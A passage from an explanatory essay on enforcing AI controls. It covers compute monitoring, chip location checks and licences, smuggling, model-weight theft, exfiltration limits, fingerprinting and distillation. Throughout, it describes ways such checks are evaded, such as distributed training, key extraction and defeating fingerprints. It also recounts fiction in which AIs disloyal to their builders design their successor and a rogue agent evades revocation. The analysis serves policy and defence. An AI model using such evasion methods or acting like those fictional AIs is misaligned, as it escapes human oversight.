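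Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter rules in stages. The United States and China, which would have to lead the agreement, did not join even the much weaker Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

### The cluster gets smaller every year

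Better algorithms would weaken chip monitoring, much as Naismith's low-power generator weakens the Authority's ban. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a builder could match the model in the worked example with about 1,200 chips and under 2 megawatts. After seven years the builder would need about fifteen chips, fewer than the MIRI draft allows anyone to keep without monitoring.

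The result is very sensitive to the rate. The table shows how many chips a 90-day run would need to reach the same level of ability if the rate were slower or faster.

| Years from now | Halving each year | Falling threefold each year | Falling fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 260 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 130 | 10 |
| 7 | 250 | 15 | 1 |

Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer, cut the necessary computation about 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The transformer is the design behind most modern language models. Another jump of this size could leave the agreement's thresholds far too high with little warning, whereas steady progress would give enforcers time to adjust them.

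Falling computing requirements help imitators more than pioneers. The first developer to reach a new ability usually needs the most computation, so a search for large clusters may still find that project. Others can then reach the same ability with a smaller cluster that is much easier to hide. An enforcer who wants to stop the ability from ever spreading therefore has to watch smaller and smaller sites.

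One response is to lower the thresholds every year, but they would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and say that trying would be morally undesirable. Monitoring them would mean something like the household surveillance in Doctorow's "I, Robot".

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research so that AI algorithms stop improving. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough to make interviews and whistleblower schemes practical. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, because a new technique would be a sign of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm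 on paper and email it to others.

### Splitting one run between many sites

A builder can also divide a training run between several smaller data centres, but the centres then have to exchange a lot of data. During training, each group of chips calculates corrections to the model's weights and shares them with the other groups, usually after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, one exchange is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes over a link that carries one gigabit per second. In a run of a million steps, the transfers alone would take about 35 years.

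Engineers get round this by having each site work alone for longer before it shares its corrections. If the sites exchange corrections once every 500 steps, the transfers take only 26 days. Sharing less often can make the training less efficient, but a builder who wants to stay hidden may accept that.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-weight model called INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of thumb given earlier, which is above the level at which the MIRI draft would require monitoring but less than a thousandth of the compute in the worked example. Later runs have probably been larger, and a government with fast private links between its sites could train much larger models this way than a company using the public internet.

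Scher and Thiergart treat distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification. They give the example of a 5,000-chip site that could take part in a larger secret run. Seven such sites, each drawing 7 megawatts, could complete the run in the worked example. If inspectors exempted sites of that size, a builder could avoid inspection by keeping each site below the limit. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres. Under the MIRI draft's much lower limit, the builder would need about 2,000 sites with sixteen chips each. Every site would need space, electricity and somebody to look after it, so word of the project would be much more likely to leak.

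Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The outside connection is fast enough for the text that users send and receive, but too slow for the corrections that training needs. If inspectors limited it to ten megabits a second, the chips could still send out about 300,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, but one exchange of corrections for the 70-billion-weight model would take 31 hours. Even if the chips exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, the transfers would take seven years in total.

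Inspectors could probably apply this limit with only minor changes to existing equipment, and without seeing anyone's code. But they would need physical access to the chips, so they couldn't apply it at sites they haven't found. A builder could also compress the corrections to a tenth of their size, which would cut the seven years to about eight and a half months, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit as compression improved.

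Newer training methods may weaken the limit further. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a program rewards the successful ones. Much of the computation therefore goes into generating text, which is inference. Separate sites can do this work and send back mostly text, although they still need updated weights from time to time. An inspector who sees only the type of computation might mistake these sites for an ordinary chatbot service. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only the initial training or the later stages as well.

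### Once the model is finished

Data-centre monitoring can detect someone training a new AI, but it can hardly detect a finished copy running on a few chips. On the assumptions used above, training gpt-oss-120B took the equivalent of about 1,600 chips running for 90 days. OpenAI designed the finished model to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and published the weights for anyone to download. Much larger models would also fit within the MIRI draft's allowance. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each.

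Scher and colleagues recognise this limit. They want an agreement in force before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because once such a model exists, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping such a model's weights inside one secure, closely monitored data centre. If somebody gets a copy out, investigators have to look for a handful of chips among millions.

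## Chips and digital credentials that report or refuse

Finding that handful of chips would be much easier if every chip reported its own location or refused to run a model without permission. Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) describes a society that has had such chips for years. The chips give the enforcers enormous power, and using that power nearly brings down an occupied building.

### The Secure Hardware Environment

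The novel's Secure Hardware Environment, or SHE, is a security layer inside computer hardware. Boing Boing (2006) quotes a newspaper report of a talk in which Vinge described it as reserving a small part of every chip for regulatory use. The SHE comes with new chips and the old ones become obsolete, so nobody has to confiscate old computers. Police, tax collectors, security agencies and copyright owners each have their own reasons for wanting to control the hardware, so it doesn't take a conspiracy.

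The SHE works through digital certificates. A certificate is a small file in which an authority vouches for whoever holds a particular secret key. A higher authority may certify that authority, and so on up to a few "apex" authorities. Websites already prove their identity this way. In the novel, almost everything depends on certificates, from flying an airliner to moving data inside a processor. If an apex authority revokes its certificates, everything that relies on them stops working.

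### Pulling the plug on Rabbit

Rabbit is an online agent that appears as a cartoon rabbit and may be an AI. Three intelligence officers, from Europe, Japan and India, hire it to get them into a biotechnology laboratory in San Diego, and it then breaks into their military network. The European officer, Günberk Braun, has discovered that Rabbit depends on certificates from a single apex authority, Credit Suisse. Billions of unknown paths connect the two, so he can't single out Rabbit's certificates. Instead, he has Credit Suisse revoke certificates worldwide. The officers expect that if Rabbit is an AI, none of it will survive.

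In Europe, trains and aircraft stop smoothly and nobody dies, but in San Diego, robots lose track of their positions, and a forklift falls and crushes a woman's leg. The university library, which uses motors to keep its balance, begins to topple. US Marines save it by firing in their own control equipment, and they take over civilian devices across the campus. American analysts don't know that an allied officer caused the collapse, and suspect terrorists. The force that the Marines send to San Diego includes nuclear weapons as a last resort.

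Rabbit lasts several more minutes by using other authorities and filing automated legal appeals against the revocations. Then its image freezes and disappears, and the officers' analysts agree that it is gone. Two months later, a librarian reveals that he has been cured of a brain condition, as Rabbit had promised. He thinks Rabbit is lying low, but the cure could be a coincidence, and Vinge leaves open whether Rabbit survived. Braun completes the intervention step of the enforcement chain but cannot reliably check that it worked.

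MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006) calls the SHE an "unhackable foundation", but investigators in the novel conclude that Rabbit compromised it, though they don't know how. Xiu Xiang, who designed the SHE, also gets round it. When a driverless car refuses to take her up an unlisted road, she destroys its controls with an illegal cutter that she built from legal parts in a school workshop.

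### Chips that enforce a treaty

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree to replace their rival superintelligent AIs with a single new one, Consensus-1. Chipmakers convert their stock into tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1. The two existing AIs suggest the plan and design their successor, but neither is loyal to the people who built it, and Consensus-1 eventually kills almost everyone. The treaty hardware makes this worse because it also prevents anyone from running a safer AI.

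The enforcers in the scenario fail because they rely on the AIs they are trying to control. Human engineers would need to design such hardware themselves, or at least understand it well enough to find a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues list a more basic unsolved problem: how to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a later proposal by the *AI 2027* team to give the controls to rival governments. One option is for each country to hold kill switches for the other's new computing hardware. If the agreement collapsed, each could destroy what the other had added since signing it. This would not require trusting an AI, but both countries would have to trust that no hacker or reckless official could trigger the switches.

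### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to check the signature.

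The number is different each time, so nobody can replay an old answer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the chip or the network spent some of that time processing the message, the chip is closer still.

This can rule out some locations, though it doesn't give an address. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds isn't there. It could still be in Malaysia. Ruling out the mainland is harder for a chip in Taiwan, because the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest point. A landmark on the Taiwanese coast there would have to receive a reply within 1.3 milliseconds. Radio signals travel 1.5 times as fast as signals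 in fibre, so an inspector who suspects a private radio link should use 1,500 km as the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply.

A late reply is much weaker evidence than a quick one, since ordinary network traffic can delay it. The server can reduce false alarms by sending many messages and keeping only the fastest reply. If traffic delays nine replies in ten, independently of one another, the chance that it delays a hundred in a row is about 1 in 38,000. Some data centres are disconnected from the internet for security, so their chips could not reply and an inspector would have to visit the site.

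Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location. For example, a computer in Singapore could use the key to answer the location-check messages while the chip runs in China.

The check also detects only chips that have moved. A thief can run a stolen model on a chip that is where its owner said it would be, and an AI that has copied itself onto a rented server can run on such a chip too. To stop either, the enforcer needs to know what the chip is running or be able to make the chip refuse to run the model.

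### Records, licences and seals

Many chips can already prove what software they started with. When switched on, such a chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its basic software and refuses to load an altered version. It can then calculate and sign a short fingerprint of the software, which someone elsewhere can compare with the fingerprint of the approved version. Companies use these features to protect their data from hackers, but an enforcer would also want to know what the chip did after it started.

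Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a second processor beside the AI chip that would produce verifiable claims about its past and future behaviour. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, that it could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the job the operator declared, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

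An AI chip could require a licence to run, and stop or slow down when the licence expires. A regulator would sign a file that allows one particular chip to run for a fixed time or perform a fixed number of operations, and the chip would count its own use. The operator could deliver a new licence on a memory stick, so this would also work in a data centre with no internet connection. James Petrie proposed a licensing scheme of this kind for AI chips in 2024.

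If somebody stole the 32,000 chips needed for the 90-day training run in the previous section, each with a new 30-day licence, they could complete only a third of the run. Shorter licences would stop the thief sooner but make the system more fragile. If every chip needed a new licence each day, a fault at the regulator lasting more than a day would also shut down every law-abiding user's chips.

Chips could also refuse to run any model that lacks an approved signature, much as games consoles refuse pirated games. In 2010, however, hackers worked out the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, because Sony had reused a number that should have been random for each signature. They could then sign their own programs, and the consoles would accept them.

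All these methods need protection against people who open the chip. A tamper-evident seal shows that somebody has broken in, but it works only if an inspector checks it. An active enclosure erases the keys or destroys the chip when it detects an intrusion. Banks already use small security devices that erase their keys in this way. An AI server is harder to enclose because it needs a steady flow of air or liquid to carry away several kilowatts of heat.

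| Mechanism | What it tells or does | How somebody might defeat it | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows that a chip is within a certain distance | Extract the key, or keep the chip offline | Demonstrated; optional software from Nvidia |
| Signed record of the software at start-up | Shows whether a chip started with approved software | Exploit a flaw in the approved software | Exists in many recent chips |
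| Signed record of all the work a chip has done | Shows whether its owner declared the work honestly | Disguise forbidden work as permitted work | Proposal |
| Expiring licence | Stops or slows a chip that has no current permission | Forge a licence, or reset the counter | Proposal for AI chips |
| Tamper-evident or self-destructing enclosure | Reveals or punishes physical interference | Find a way in that the sensors miss | Exists for small security devices; needs development for AI servers |

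Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips could eventually check how people use AI chips with a smaller margin of error than any other method, although for now a determined state could probably get round them.

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The immediate reason for American interest in location checks is smuggling. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about where the chips go. If 140,000 chips were smuggled and all were as fast as those in the worked example, they could carry out four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

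Court cases give smaller but firmer figures. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. At the H100 price used earlier, this would be about 5,000 chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had claimed there was "no evidence" that chips were being diverted, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports location checks.

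In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro, over about $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the group sent many of the servers on to China and set out dummies for auditors to inspect. An auditor who only counted servers could miss a dummy. Auditors could detect one by asking each server to sign a random number with its chip's key, which a dummy could not do.

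The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025 by Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, would require location verification for advanced AI chips and make chipmakers report possible diversions (Washington Examiner, *Pass the Chip Security Act*). A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, would have accepted audits or certain company certifications instead of a timed reply. An August version would have required location verification for exported chips within a year of the law taking effect (House Rules Committee, 2025). The text Huizenga offered in June 2026 begins by requiring the government to assess possible methods (House Rules Committee, 2026).

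The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in 2026. On 15 July, *Tech* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Banks's office, said the Senate was likely to add it to the annual defence bill, but that much was still undecided. Congress often doesn't finish the defence bill until December. The Senate had already passed a separate bill in May that would reward people who report chip smuggling, and sent it to the House (New Kerala (2026)).

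The technology for a basic check is available. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that some companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also support the bill. Those companies could gain business from it.

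Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed its own software to estimate a chip's location, partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia says it cannot use the software to switch off their chips. The software may help an honest owner find stolen equipment, but a smuggler will not install it.

### Old chips, other manufacturers and back doors

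New rules would do little about the chips people already own. Software can add a basic location check to some of them, but Baker and colleagues warn that countries may have to replace insecure chips to get stronger guarantees. Some external monitoring devices could be fitted to older hardware instead. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* argues that, because today's chips have such limited security, the only feasible option short of destroying them is to gather them at declared sites for inspection.

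Waiting for old chips to become obsolete, as Vinge imagined, would take longer than it seems, because the danger depends on how many are left, not on their share of the total. An enforcer would have to wait until the old chips wore out or could no longer provide enough computing power for newer AI models.

An American law also can't control chips that a foreign company designs and makes, such as Huawei's. Inspectors could track those chips from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart propose, but only if the foreign government cooperated. Another bill before Congress would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. That may slow Chinese manufacturers, but it gives them no reason to adopt American controls. A treaty would require both sides to accept the same hardware, which would probably be hard to negotiate. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security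 risks in a chip it sold there.

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would give attackers new ways into the systems that depend on the chips. The Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993, is a precedent for this worry. It encrypted phone calls but let officials recover the keys. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption.

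Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill expressly does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. That is a good answer for a simple location check, which only needs the chip to sign a number, but it would not be for expiring licences, because whoever controls the licences can shut down a hospital or a rival company. Requiring several parties to approve any enforcement would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but it would also slow the response to an emergency.

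### Revoking credentials that innocent people share

Braun's revocation in *Rainbows End* is an extreme version of a problem that real certificate authorities have faced. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, but Microsoft delayed doing so in the Netherlands to give the Dutch government time to replace the DigiNotar certificates it used. In 2020 another authority, Let's Encrypt, discovered a bug that affected about three million certificates and announced that it would revoke them. It left more than a million in place after the deadline because revoking them would have disrupted too many websites.

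The obvious remedy is to make each credential cover less. If every chip has its own key, an enforcer can revoke one without affecting the others. A cloud company can go further and cancel one customer's account while other customers keep using the same chip. Braun had no such option because he couldn't separate Rabbit's certificates from everybody else's.

Narrow credentials work well if the AI uses its own account. If it uses passwords stolen from thousands of customers, cancelling those customers' accounts would interrupt their work too. The enforcer could exempt hospitals and air traffic control to avoid deaths, but the AI would then have a strong reason to break into the exempt systems first.

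## Noticing and answering the theft of a model

A chip that proves its location does not protect the model running on it. A company that wants to keep its model has to notice quickly when the weights are leaving, because nobody has a reliable way to get a copy back.

### The theft of Agent-2

The most detailed imagined theft is in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of its AI research. Chinese planners have considered stealing the company's weights since mid-2026, but the prospect of detection delays them. They expect OpenBrain to notice a theft and tighten its security, so they think they may get only one chance and wait for a better model than Agent-1.

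In February 2027, they use an insider's login to copy about three terabytes in under two hours. Early one morning, a monitoring program built on the older Agent-1 detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House.

This alarm is plausible because it relies on a physical sign and a sensor to detect it, though the sensor would need to be fairly good. Three terabytes in two hours is about 0.4 gigabytes a second, less than half of 1% of what the data centre can send, so a meter on the total traffic would hardly move. The program has to compare each machine's traffic with what that machine normally sends.

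The scenario is less clear about when the alarm goes off. In one of its technical notes, the thieves either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expects the US government to find out "within a month". These accounts are consistent only if the program notices the transfer afterwards, perhaps in the logs, when it is too late to stop it.

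The scenario covers attribution in one sentence, which describes the signs of a state operation as "unmistakable" but doesn't list them. Real investigators would compare the intruders' tools and servers with those from earlier break-ins and question whoever owned the login, which can take weeks.

The United States then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the Chinese project that now has Agent-2. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has gathered 40% of its AI computing power at one site and cut that site's outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan while DeepCent gets Agent-2 running.

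None of this recovers the copy. A cyberattack could have eliminated it only by reaching every backup, and the new security protects only later models. OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, which works well for Agent-3 because that model is about ten terabytes and would be slow to send over the remaining connections. The stolen copy loses value as OpenBrain's own models improve, but it remains as dangerous as when it was stolen.

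Meta had a milder version of this problem in 2023. About a week after it began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already downloaded copies.

### RAND's five levels

OpenBrain has reached security level 3 ("SL3") when China steals its model. The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, which describes 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

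| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget and team |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million and about 10 people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million and about 100 people |
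| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people |

The theft of Agent-2 is unsurprising on this scale, since SL3 isn't meant to stop a state. Dean makes the levels testable by requiring a 95% chance that the attacker fails to take the weights within two months.

Real companies' security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024 and thought Google might be at SL3. He expected the leading American companies to reach SL3 during 2026, but his estimates of their starting point are now two years old.

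The companies' statements are hard to translate into RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures around the weights of its most capable model. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal gangs and most other attackers, but not states that target it specifically or employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. This is roughly SL3 without protection against insiders, which is the hardest part. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND's levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but outsiders can't tell from it which level the company's data centres achieve.

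SL5 is still mainly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only a first revision of the requirements. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Dean thinks even a top-priority government programme would need about twelve months to go from SL3 to SL5.

### Fewer people and protected memory

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could work with them in 2024, and that a rival state has recruited or coerced about 0.5% of staff with access to important secrets, roughly the rate among the top staff of the Manhattan Project. If the same rate applies to people with access to weights, and each case is independent, a company with 1,000 such people has a 99% chance of employing at least one spy. The chance falls to 39% with 100 people and about 10%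 with 20.

A company can also require two people to approve any access. The chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair are spies is only about one in 40,000. The requirement works less well if one of the two approves requests without reading them.

Encrypting a model's weights protects them from people who get hold of a disk or tap a cable. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the machine, which gets the key only if it is running approved software. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and *CloakLM* (2026) warns that an attacker who can read the chip's memory may still be able to reconstruct the model. It proposes breaking up and shuffling the weights in memory so that a copy is hard to reassemble. In *AI 2027*, the thieves steal the encryption keys along with the weights.

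### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are unusual secrets because they are so large. A company can exploit this by limiting how much data its secure machines may send out. The time a thief needs is then:

time = file size ÷ permitted rate

| Permitted rate | Two-terabyte model | Ten-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 28 hours |
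| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 12 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 116 days |

The limit cannot be as low as a security team might like, because customers need their answers. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), companies that run models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. A site that sends out 300 gigabytes of answers a day needs an average of about 3.5 megabytes per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have a two-terabyte model in just under a week.

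The paper therefore proposes checking the answers for hidden stolen data. A trusted computer re-runs a sample of the requests and compares its answers with the ones the server sent. They won't always match, because models choose some words at random and chips round numbers slightly differently, so the method first measures how much difference is normal. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, it cut the amount a thief could hide to below 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. That would make the theft more than 200 times slower, so the week would become more than three and a half years.

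A delay helps only if somebody is watching. At one megabyte per second, a company that checks its traffic every day will find the theft after the thief has taken at most 86 gigabytes, about 4% of a two-terabyte file and probably useless without the rest. If the company reviews its logs once a month, the thief may have the whole model before anybody looks. At one gigabyte per second, even the engineer in the first section, who cut the link after fifty minutes, would have been too late.

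Google had evidence of an employee's theft in its records long before it noticed the theft. Over about a year from May 2022, an engineer named Linwei Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computers to a personal account. Google found those uploads only in December 2023, when it searched its records of his network activity after learning that he had spoken at a Beijing investor conference as the head of his own company. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

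Ding took documents rather than weights, and a data limit does little to protect ideas. Dean's example of a valuable leak is one kilobyte, two billion times smaller than a two-terabyte model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for such knowledge. It notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The thief would still need to train a model, however, and the searches for data centres described earlier might detect the training.

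### Recognising a stolen model later

If the alarm fails, the owner may still be able to recognise the model when it turns up. An investigator can compare the suspect model's weights with the original's or ask it questions.

Comparing two models' weights can show whether one was adapted from the other, because training starts from random numbers. Models that started from different random numbers have weights that match no better than chance, while a model adapted from another keeps traces of the original. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Their tests still worked after a good deal of further training.

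This method can lead to a dispute without resolving it. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied basing its model on another company's. Alibaba had released Qwen's weights for anyone to use, so the dispute was about credit and licences. Outsiders could compare the models only because Huawei had also published its weights, which a thief is unlikely to do.

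If people can reach a model only through a website, the owner needs a fingerprint that appears in its answers. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give particular odd replies to a few secret questions, and can later ask a suspected copy the same questions. If an unrelated model has one chance in 1,000 of giving each reply, its chance of matching on three independent questions is one in a billion.

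That calculation assumes the thief leaves the fingerprint alone. Anshul Nasery and colleagues tested ten recent methods in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) and found that someone who controls the stolen model could defeat all ten without making it much less useful. A match is therefore good evidence that a model was copied, though failing to find one does little to rule that out.

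Even a match may not mean that anyone has stolen the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, over ten days. An investigator who put the secret questions to "Kimi" during that time might have received answers from Claude itself.

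All of these tests require access to the suspect model. DeepCent uses Agent-2 for its own research and has no reason to offer it to the public, so the United States would need a spy to examine it. A fingerprint check is just as unlikely to catch a private user who runs a stolen model at home.

### When only access leaks

Most of the publicly documented leaks in 2025 and 2026 let outsiders use a model but didn't give them its weights. In 2025 an employee of xAI accidentally published a key that gave access to at least 60 of the company's private models. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee, but the key still worked nearly two months later. In a case from Anthropic's report, criminals stole a customer's key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

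A leaked key is much easier to deal with than stolen weights because the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can end the misuse by cancelling the key, but first has to find out which key leaked.

### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking any file. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The practice is often legitimate. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper.

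The dispute in 2026 was over distilling other companies' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more exchanges. The September report raised the figures again.

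| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
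| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't show which company was the most active. They may also have risen partly because Anthropic got better at spotting the traffic.

An alarm that looks for a large outgoing file would miss all of this. If an average answer has 2,000 tokens at four bytes each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 1.2 terabytes of text, as much as the weights of a large model. But the text left as ordinary answers to what looked like thousands of customers.

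Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. One request for help with data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts are suspicious, especially if those accounts share payment methods. It traced the campaigns through network addresses and details attached to the requests, and some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training.

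Three US security agencies followed with their own accusations on 8 September, naming six Chinese companies and alleging that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

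The companies have said little. None of the first three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusation, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. But in July, when people outside Moonshot speculated that its new model, Kimi K3, was a distilled copy, Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied it and credited K3's performance to original design work, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). When a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3, another Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record, since K3 came out only 15 days after Fable, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

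The joke is a good reply to the claim that K3 depends mainly on Fable, but it doesn't answer the charge about 17 other models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that independent researchers also complained about the lack of evidence. Anthropic can see who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check its logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The logs also don't show how much a model gained from the answers. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

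China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including in the US, use distillation. They do, but the argument doesn't address the fake accounts. A distilled model, like any newly built one, counts as rogue only if its builder had no right to build it.

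Anthropic now bans whole networks of accounts at once, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training. In October it said early results showed that distillers could collect 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but that could mean nearly 10,000 mistakes on a service with ten million requests a day. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

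## Finding an AI that copies itself across computers

Cancelling a key doesn't stop a model that has set up working copies on other people's computers. Somebody has to find each copy among millions of machines.

### The agency that noticed Webmind

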